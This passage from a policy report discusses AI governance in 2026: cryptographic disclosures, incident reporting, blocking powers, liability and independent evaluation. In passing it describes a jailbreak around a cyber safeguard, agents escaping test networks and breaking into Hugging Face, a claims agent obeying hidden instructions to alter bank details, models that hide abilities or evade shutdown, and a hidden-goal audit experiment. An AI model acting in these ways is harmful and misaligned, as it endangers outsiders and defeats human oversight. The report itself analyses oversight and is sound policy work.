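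The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish function-based criteria, which would depend on what an organisation does. This is a good idea, partly because it draws attention to how many other people a partner can protect. A company whose software runs in a thousand hospitals can protect all of them with one repair, while even a very large hospital can mostly protect only itself. Reasonable criteria would also cover whether the organisation has staff who can use the model, can keep its access secure, and will agree to use the model only for defence and to report what it finds.

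Publishing these criteria would reveal nothing about the NSA's classified benchmark. Officials might have good reason to keep some partners' names secret, since attackers would target them, but they could still publish how many partners there are and what kinds of work those partners do.

The order also directed CISA to issue guidance that would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But a small organisation, such as a rural hospital with two computer technicians, probably can't do much with a frontier model. It would gain more from timely patches for the software it already uses and help installing them.

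### What the labs told the government about encryption

Some flaws can't be fixed quickly. Most websites, banks and messaging services rely on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which are based on mathematical problems that are believed to be too hard for ordinary computers to solve in a useful amount of time. A large quantum computer could solve them, so governments were already planning to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, and in 2026 AI became another reason to move quickly.

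*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They had been discussing the matter with the administration since the summer.

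The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The request came weeks before the news report, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company complied. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the NSA disputed them on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

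On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum methods faster. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance told these operators to remove several kinds of encryption, including some that websites commonly use. Eight technology companies backed the government's effort, but the NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affected, according to Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

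A joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 December gave a little more detail but did not mention a pause (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop similar attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

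### Whether to slow the research

The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes careful disclosure and closer work between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But a company can delay publishing a discovery while still looking for new ones. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. No one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. If American researchers stopped looking, a hostile government could find the same weakness and keep it secret.

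Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite the argument would rather not pause. Despite these interests, it is a good argument for continuing to look for weaknesses, though a less persuasive one for turning a weakness into a cheap, working attack. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a finished attack would be much more useful to a thief than evidence that a method is weak. Defenders do need a rough idea of what an attack would cost to know how fast they must move, but a small, well-guarded team could work that out. If the NSA did ask for something like this, that part of its request was reasonable.

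Secrecy about the affected methods is harder to judge. Naming them would tell attackers where to look, but outsiders quickly began to work out which they were from the NSA's guidance and from leaks. Soghoian describes one expert who inferred from the guidance that there was an attack on common elliptic curves, and another who had heard from a source that a particular curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. Skilled attackers could use the same clues. Meanwhile, Bitcoin fell sharply, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports a US official's assurance that people didn't need to hoard food.

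Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that breaks important systems. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, posted one short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. NIST would have done better to name the methods that organisations should replace first, without explaining the attacks, because a bank or hospital most needs to know the order of replacement.

The NSA's interest in breaking codes also makes it an awkward source of such warnings. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, a question nobody without access to classified information can answer. Companies should report such discoveries to NIST's cryptographers at the same time, and a few cleared outside experts should advise on when to publish.

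### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 to spread such warnings. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. NASA had technical expertise and no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

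A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report. Experienced analysts read it and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove the pilot's name and return the part of the form that carried it, stamped with the date, so NASA no longer knows who wrote the report. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA may add the anonymous version to a database that anyone can search.

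The stamped slip gives pilots a reason to report. If the FAA learns about the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it normally won't fine a pilot who reported within ten days or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

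The system can't measure how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to report. NASA also can't make anyone fix a problem. But the reports reveal hazards that a regulator relying on inspections and crashes would miss.

### What could carry over to AI

The easiest feature to copy is a recipient that has no power over the people reporting. The NSA would be a poor choice because a developer might hesitate to describe a near miss to an agency that could delay its next product. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A non-profit research organisation would be better, provided it did not also assess models for the NSA. In 2024 MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, launched a scheme for sharing anonymised AI incidents that could serve as a starting point.

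Anonymity is much harder to copy. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only about five leading frontier developers, so a description of an unusual break-in by an advanced agent would probably identify the company. Removing names would work far better for the thousands of integrators and deployers. It could sometimes protect individual employees too, though a manager may recognise an incident that only three people saw. Employees would also need legal protection, because confidentiality agreements may forbid them to report.

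AI companies could receive limited protection from penalties for incidents they report, on terms like the FAA's. Suppose an agent gets past the first barrier around its test environment, but a second one stops it. A developer that reported this within ten days could avoid a fine for the faulty barrier, but could still be fined for failing to repair it. The protection should not cover incidents that harm outsiders, or replace the reports that the law already requires. Otherwise a company could break into someone else's network and avoid a penalty by reporting it.

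An AI report might also contain a working method of attack, which a pilot's account of a missed altitude rarely includes. The recipient would have to publish only a general warning and keep the details private until developers had fixed the flaw.

The benefits agency could gain a lot from such a system. Suppose a caseworker notices that the claims agent changed a claimant's bank details after reading a document with hidden instructions. The agency might treat this as an isolated mistake. But if two other agencies, using products from different integrators, had reported similar incidents, an analyst could see that all three products ran on the same model. The analyst could then warn the model's developer and every integrator using the model, without revealing which agencies had reported the problem.

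## Who can stop a model and who pays for harm

Developers can learn of faults through a reporting system, but forcing them to fix a fault or compensate anyone harmed by it takes legal power. Stopping a model can mean blocking its release, ordering changes to it or suspending access to it. After harm occurs, a state can fine the company, and victims can sue for damages.

### Who holds each power today

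| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse release | Nobody by statute, although the White House has obtained delays by asking | Nobody approves general-purpose models in advance | Nobody |
| Order changes | The Federal Trade Commission, if a company has deceived consumers or treated them unfairly | The European Commission for models; mostly national authorities for products built on them | The data protection regulator, where personal data is involved; Ofcom, for online services under the Online Safety Act |
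| Suspend access | The Commerce Department, through export controls on foreign users | The Commission, which can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The data protection regulator can halt the use of personal data; a court can block an online service at Ofcom's request |
| Fine | State attorneys general, through the courts | The Commission, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The data protection regulator, up to 4 percent of turnover or £17.5 million; Ofcom, up to 10 percent or £18 million |
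| Sue after harm | Victims and state attorneys general | Victims, in national courts | Victims |

British regulators can act against a model only indirectly, such as through their powers over the personal data it uses. If an official thought a model could help someone make a pathogen, they could only ask the developer to withhold it. American officials have more power over foreigners' use of an American model than over Americans' use of it, even though their government is worried about attacks on American hospitals.

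Suspending a model affects more people than refusing to release it, because customers already depend on it. If officials suspended the model that the claims agent runs on, caseworkers would immediately have to take back 5,000 claims a week. Officials should therefore try a narrower order first where they can, such as one to switch off a model's help with hacking. The benefits agency also needs a tested fallback, because it will have no say in the decision.

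### How the European Commission can act against a model

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It normally starts by asking the developer for documents. If the documents don't resolve its concerns, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

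The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. The developer has a right to be heard first, and the EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

This procedure is fairer than an informal request from a head of government, but it is slower and mostly begins after release. It would do little about a research prototype that a company uses only in its own laboratory in California.

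European authorities have also acted under older laws, sometimes quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. Within two weeks, the authority published conditions for its return. OpenAI added privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and restored the service on 28 April.

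### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. It probably had little choice, because a company that sells access online rarely knows its customers' nationalities.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who had raised security concerns about Anthropic's models with senior officials that week, according to one unnamed source in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* adds that Amazon's contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the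 letter to Anthropic. Neither report establishes that Jassy's warning caused the order.

According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguard meant to stop people using Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software.

Anthropic said that the restrictions were an export control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and the department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022. Its rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

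One weakness in the legal argument is that a customer who types questions into a model never receives the model itself, and the department has generally advised that using software over the internet without downloading it is not an export. But the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies, so a developer would have to bring a narrower case, for example under the Constitution, while its product stayed off the market.

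The order was also poorly suited to the problem. It applied even to a Canadian researcher who wanted to repair the fault, though a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation called it "not well thought-out" and pointed out that it barred Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from research and development. Some of the experts puzzled by the order favour export controls on advanced models, so they objected to how the government had used the power.

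Defenders of the order spoke mostly about results. A senior official told Axios that Lutnick was "fixing a problem", and a White House spokesperson said that the president's team was protecting critical infrastructure. They have a reasonable case. If a model can find flaws faster than security teams can repair them, a government that learns of a working jailbreak may need to act within hours. In June, the government had no law written for that purpose.

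Amazon's part in the affair is awkward because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, runs Claude in its data centres and sells access to it, but also offers competing models. Hosting Claude put Amazon in a good position to notice a security problem and gave it customers to protect. Its warning is more believable because, as an investor, it stood to lose money if Anthropic's best products disappeared, though it might also have gained as a competitor. Officials should welcome such warnings, record who gave them and have someone without a stake in either company test them.

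Within days, Chris Fall of the government's testing centre held technical meetings in Washington, and Lutnick discussed wider access to advanced models at the G7 summit. By November, Anthropic was selling a later version, Fable 5.2. Other developers could learn little from the episode about which repair would satisfy officials. The Italian authority had avoided this problem in 2023 by publishing its conditions.

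Foreign governments noticed that Washington could easily cut them off. By July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology, according to a news report reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*.

### Three proposals for a federal law

Three serious proposals now in Congress would replace such improvised orders with a statute. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the first version. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff has announced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, 3 December). The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

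Hashim and colleagues find that all three have the same basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
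| Who decides on release | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | The new regulator, which must approve each advanced model | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |
| What triggers a block | An imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version | Lack of approval | Unacceptable danger; an emergency order for serious and immediate danger |
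| Penalties and liability | Up to $1 million per violation per day, in the July version | Approval before release is the main means of control | Civil penalties; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act would fine developers daily, so one that broke a single rule for a year could owe $365 million, according to the July summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the rules. But the act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company could comply fully and still have a weak safety framework.

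The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Government would set its standards, and the testing centre could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal deals directly with AI that speeds up its own development. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise due process for developers as well as "targeted emergency authority".

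The emergency power would start almost immediately. During the 18 months before most of the other measures apply, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model without having the standards and evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision. That is still better than the June arrangement, but the final text should require the secretary to give reasons, and the order should expire after a few weeks unless a court or an independent panel renews it.

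### How much danger should justify a block?

The July FRONTIER bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The definition sets no minimum probability for the harm, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A model with a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people would cause 100 deaths on average, but lawyers could still dispute whether 1 percent is "material".

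The word "imminent" causes more trouble because it could keep officials from blocking a dangerous release in time. If tests showed that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the developer could argue that no attack was imminent because an attacker would still need months to obtain equipment and practise. If the developer then published the weights, officials could not recall the copies. A better trigger for blocking a release would be a demonstrated dangerous ability together with inadequate safeguards. Imminence makes more sense as a test for suspending a model that thousands of customers already use.

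Another bill would allow intervention at lower levels of harm. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it. Possible triggers include at least 10 deaths, $100 million of economic damage, and an AI system that hides its abilities or evades shutdown. The last trigger is useful because it could let officials act before anyone gets hurt.

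Anthropic has proposed a narrower power in a draft bill that it had been showing to lawmakers and that Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk that exceeded California's thresholds and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Unlike the FRONTIER bill, the draft does not cover chemical weapons. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

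Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft bill arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This could well be right, because the words "only if" in a statute might rule out the export controls that officials used in June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that outcome because it was subject to those controls, but it also has a fair point, since the June order followed no published test.

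In New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft bill's requirements for testing, transparency, independent evaluation and security. But four days after the leak, Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the company would revise the draft.

### Binding standards, state laws and queues

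On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory safety standards set by government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), has signatories as different as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. The revised FRONTIER Act falls short of their demands because it leaves the standards to developers.

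Their argument relies on the summer's incidents, in which promises did not prevent break-ins. The incidents don't show that officials would have written better rules in time, but officials don't have to know everything about a model to forbid, say, running an attack agent on a network that can reach the internet.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026, Cato Institute) argues that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. For frontier developers, the differences between state laws are fairly small so far. California and New York define large developers in the same way, and a company that reports ordinary incidents within New York's 72 hours also meets California's deadline. Compliance would cost more if states set conflicting technical standards, for example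 by requiring different safeguards for the same model.

The harm from replacing state laws depends on what replaces them. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden many state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall as written because it would have removed so many of those laws. It seems right to weigh a federal bill against the state laws it would displace. Congress could reasonably override a state rule where it has set an equally strong one on the same subject, and leave the rest alone.

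Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. In exchange, it would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

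Compulsory approval could also create a queue. Suppose the testing centre has 25 specialists and each review takes 12 of them six weeks. The centre could run two reviews at a time and finish about 17 a year. If five developers each submitted a model every two months, it would receive 30 a year, and 13 would still be waiting at the end of the first year. With 250 specialists, it could finish more than 170. Congress can therefore avoid most of the delay by paying for enough staff before it makes approval compulsory. Using private verifiers, as the MONITOR Act would, also adds capacity, but it brings back the problem of developers choosing who reviews their models.

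### Negligence and the chain of companies

Blocking powers deal with a few very dangerous models. Most harm from AI will be smaller, and the usual remedy will be a lawsuit.

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused harm of a kind the law compensates. American judges sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

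*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer could isolate a test network for $200,000, and that without isolation its agents have a 5 percent chance of doing $20 million of damage to an outsider. The expected loss is $1 million, so the developer should pay for the isolation. If the agents have already escaped once, the chance might be 50 percent and the expected loss $10 million. Ignoring such a warning can therefore be strong evidence against the developer.

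The formula works less well for rare disasters, because nobody knows *P*. A victim may also struggle to prove what a company knew, since the company holds the logs.

Courts and tribunals usually look first at the organisation that dealt with the victim. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

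Courts have also let cases proceed against companies further up the chain. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to sue Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The next year a judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide, and kept Google in the case partly because it had allegedly supplied a component. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how to divide the blame.

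If the claims agent wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant would normally appeal to the agency. A negligence suit against the developer would be very hard to win, because American courts seldom let people recover purely financial losses from a company they have no contract with. The agency could recover some of its own losses from the integrator under their contract, and the integrator could then seek compensation from the developer. But developers' standard terms commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees.

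If a developer knows that its model obeys hidden instructions and tells nobody, fraudsters could use the flaw to divert, for example, $2 million of benefits. The integrator would repay the agency. If the integrator buys $120,000 of model use a year and the developer's liability is limited to one year's fees, it might recover only 6 percent of its loss, even though the developer could easily have prevented the fraud by disclosing the flaw. The limit should not apply when a developer conceals a serious fault that it knows about. A government buying for hundreds of agencies could insist on that exception.

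A new EU product liability directive makes it easier for some people harmed by AI to claim compensation. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a faulty component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The directive covers injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not refused benefits or damage to a business's servers. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

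The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions could go further by no longer requiring victims to prove that a developer was careless. This strict liability would suit an agent that escapes from a developer's own test, because only the developer controls the test and the victim has no contract with anyone. It would suit the claims agent less well, because the updated model closed hundreds of claims due to an instruction the integrator had written. The developer did not intend that result, but it was hardly to blame. The final text should make developers strictly liable for systems they run themselves and let courts divide responsibility where several companies have shaped a product.

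### California's case against OpenAI

The first big test of these ideas may come from the Hugging Face break-in, over which California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards and that the attack was a foreseeable result, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Some facts are not in serious doubt. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and METR's timeline shows that the company restarted its experiments three days after the agents caused an outage.

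As of early December, no court had ruled on the allegation that OpenAI was careless. The METR investigation can't settle the question, because its terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards. The executives' emails that The New York Times described could help show that the danger was foreseeable, but the state would have to put them before a court, and OpenAI could explain them or dispute their meaning.

OpenAI could argue that nobody had seen so many agents cooperate in this way, though that defence would be weaker for the days after the outage than for the first day. The state would also need to show that a reasonable precaution, such as cutting the agents off from the internet, would have prevented the attack.

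The case could be valuable even if California loses, because each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state may therefore learn things that an invited evaluator could not ask about. If the case settles early, much of that evidence may never become public. Penalties would normally go to the state, so Hugging Face might need to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

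### Should passing an audit protect a company?

Developers want courts to give them some credit for passing an audit. Otherwise, they might pay for an expensive review and then have a victim's lawyer use the auditor's criticisms against them, which could lead them to choose a less thorough auditor.

Full protection from lawsuits would be worse. Suppose a certified developer discovers a fault that creates a 2 percent chance of a $500 million judgment. Its expected loss is $10 million, so it has a good reason to spend $3 million on a repair. If the certificate blocks every lawsuit, the expected loss falls to zero and the developer loses that financial reason to make the repair.

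In American law, a medical device maker's protection from lawsuits depends on how closely the government has examined the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval blocks many lawsuits over devices that have gone through the government's most demanding review, which took officials about 1,200 hours on average. In an earlier case, the Court had refused this protection to devices cleared through a much lighter review, which averaged about 20 hours.

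No audit of a frontier developer is yet deep enough to justify the stronger treatment. For now, courts should treat a good audit as evidence of care, which the victim can rebut with other evidence. Congress might also exempt an audited company from punitive damages, the extra sum courts award to punish very bad conduct, if a public body chose the auditor and the company hid nothing. In its June blueprint, OpenAI moves partway towards this position by accepting liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". But as Khan observes, the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to work out a usable standard.

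Following the industry's own rules should give a company less protection from liability. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The companies that signed the September accord are writing their own standards, and a judge could one day find that they were also too slow.

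## What a working joint system would look like in practice

A court may take years to decide whether a developer was careful. Officials need to know much sooner whether the developers, testers and agencies they depend on are doing their jobs, so they need measures they can check every year.

### Seven things to measure

The pass marks in this table are suggestions.

| What a working system needs | What to measure | Pass mark |
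|---|---|---|
| Every task has an owner and a backup | Share of the main tasks for which a public list names both, and the backup already has access | All |
| Testers can publish bad news and survive it | Share of testers that kept their access and funding for two years after publishing serious criticism | All, with at least one such report a year |
| Evaluators do not depend on one client | The largest client's share of each evaluator's income | At most 15 percent |
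| Government can test each major release | Share of major releases on which government testers finished at least a week before launch | 90 percent |
| Findings change decisions | Share of serious findings that led to a change before release, or to a published reason for making none | All |
| Incidents reach those who can act | Time from discovery until everyone able to reduce the harm has a usable warning | 24 hours for the worst incidents |
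| Someone evaluates the evaluators | Share of deliberately planted faults that evaluators find | 80 percent |

A year without critical reports from testers should count as a failure of the system. Testers found serious problems in leading models throughout 2026, so if the reports stopped, the most likely explanation would be that testers could no longer publish them.

The 15 percent limit comes from accounting, where the international ethics code requires extra safeguards if one listed company supplies more than that share of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row. An evaluator funded equally by five frontier developers would get 20 percent of its income from each. To stay within the limit, it would have to earn at least a quarter of its income elsewhere, perhaps from public grants or from testing integrators' products.

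Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68 percent of them internally. It also found that the same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and that some took money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A commentary in Fortune (2026) expresses hope that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and draw engineers and security researchers into it. The Act might do so, but about five companies would still be the main customers.

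The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between outside assessors who use a different method to test a developer's safety conclusions and those who add expertise or staff to the developer's own assessment. The second kind of work is useful, but it should not count as an independent check because the developer still decides which questions to ask.

Testers could also improve their record by calling trivial bugs serious, so everyone should agree on a severity scale before testing starts.

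Officials can run a drill to measure how well warnings reach the agencies that need them. They could have one benefits agency report an invented fault in its claims agent, then time how long it takes every other agency using the same model to get a warning it can act on.

A public body could test evaluators every year by giving them a model with a planted fault, without telling them which model it was. Anthropic ran a similar test in a 2025 experiment, training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes evaluation as a growing but young field, and a yearly test would help buyers tell good evaluators from bad ones.

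### A dangerous discovery two weeks before launch

Suppose a law gives testers access to unreleased models, a public body chooses and pays the independent evaluator, and a regulator can hold back a model that combines a dangerous ability with weak safeguards. A developer plans to launch its next model on Day 15.

On the morning of Day 1, the evaluator finds that the model can break into a simulated hospital network through a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software that 3,600 real hospitals use. The model succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 0 of 10 in the developer's own tests. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand.

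The evaluator had given the model more tools, better memory and a larger budget. OpenAI emphasized the importance of these additions in its May 2026 guidance on outside evaluations, as Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains.

| Time | Who learns what | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | The evaluator's staff see the successful attacks | The lead evaluator stops the test and saves the records |
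| 12:00 | A repeat on a fresh network succeeds, and the evaluator tells the developer and the government testing centre simultaneously | The developer's head of safety restricts the model to staff working on the problem and disconnects its agents from the internet |
| 15:00 | The testing centre receives an exact copy of the model | The centre's director starts separate tests without looking at the evaluator's method |
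| 18:00 | The software's maker receives the details of the flaw in confidence | The maker starts work on a repair |
| Day 2, 09:00 | The regulator and the developer's board committee receive written notice | The regulator waits, because nobody outside can use the model yet |

Nobody publishes anything on Day 1, since a public warning would help attackers before hospitals could protect themselves. The evaluator calls the centre and the developer at the same time so that the developer can't talk it out of reporting. The integrator that supplies the benefits agency doesn't need to know yet.

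| Day | What happens | Who decides what | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The centre breaks in 5 times out of 10 using its own method | The developer adds a safeguard and keeps its launch date | Nothing |
| 7 | The evaluator and the centre each get past the safeguard within hours | The regulator blocks general release until Day 30 and gives written reasons | The delay, its end date and that it concerns cyber abilities |
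| 8 | The developer appeals | An independent panel of a judge and cleared specialists takes the case | That there is an appeal |
| 11 | The panel hears both sides | It upholds the delay but allows release to the software maker and 20 security teams | The ruling, without technical details |
| 12 | The maker issues its repair | Hospitals start installing it | The repair, and advice to install it quickly |
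| 29 | Both testers have spent a week failing to beat a rebuilt safeguard | The regulator lets its order expire | That the order will end on time |
| 30 | The last hospitals install the repair | The developer launches | A system card that describes the discovery |
| 90 | The testers finish their reports | The panel settles disputes over what the developer may remove | Both reports, including where the testers disagreed |

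Parties other than the developer can also appeal. The evaluator can ask the panel to overrule a redaction, and a security team that officials left off the list of 20 can ask for reasons. The integrator learns of the delay on Day 7 and keeps the claims agent on its current version, which the developer must keep available.

Once the order expires, the developer still chooses whether to launch. The regulator mainly decides whether to block the release, using two independent sets of results. The 15-day delay costs the developer money, but the security teams get the model 19 days before the public.

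### The same release without the testing centre

Now suppose the government testing centre has lost its staff to budget cuts. Everyone else is still in place, and the regulator has the same legal power.

The evaluator reports the same result on Day 1. The developer replies that the evaluator gave the model unrealistic help, and points to its own ten failed attempts. The regulator has nobody who can repeat the test. It could issue an order based on the evaluator's result, but it expects to lose an appeal because the developer has more specialists and the only copies of the model. So it asks both sides for more information.

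The developer adds its safeguard on Day 4. The evaluator gets past it on Day 7, and the developer disputes that result too. The regulator is still reading the replies on Day 15, and the developer launches on schedule.

Criminals take five days to get around the safeguard. The software maker issued its repair on Day 12, as before, and 200 hospitals a day are installing it. By the count on Day 20, 1,600 hospitals have the repair and the other 2,000 are exposed, the last of them until Day 30.

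The evaluator did its job and the law was adequate, but the regulator couldn't tell which party was right. A backup evaluator, such as a federally funded research centre or a foreign institute, could have resolved this by repeating the test within days, provided it already had the necessary agreements, clearances and computers. Arranging these from scratch would have taken longer than the two weeks available.

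Rehearsals are an inexpensive way for governments to find gaps in how the parties work together. Fathom ran a tabletop simulation at its Paris workshop, which included a crisis, to see how regulators, developers, deployers and verifiers would work together. Officials could run a similar simulation every year, leaving out a different party each time.

### How five jurisdictions compare

No jurisdiction could yet handle the hypothetical release well from beginning to end.

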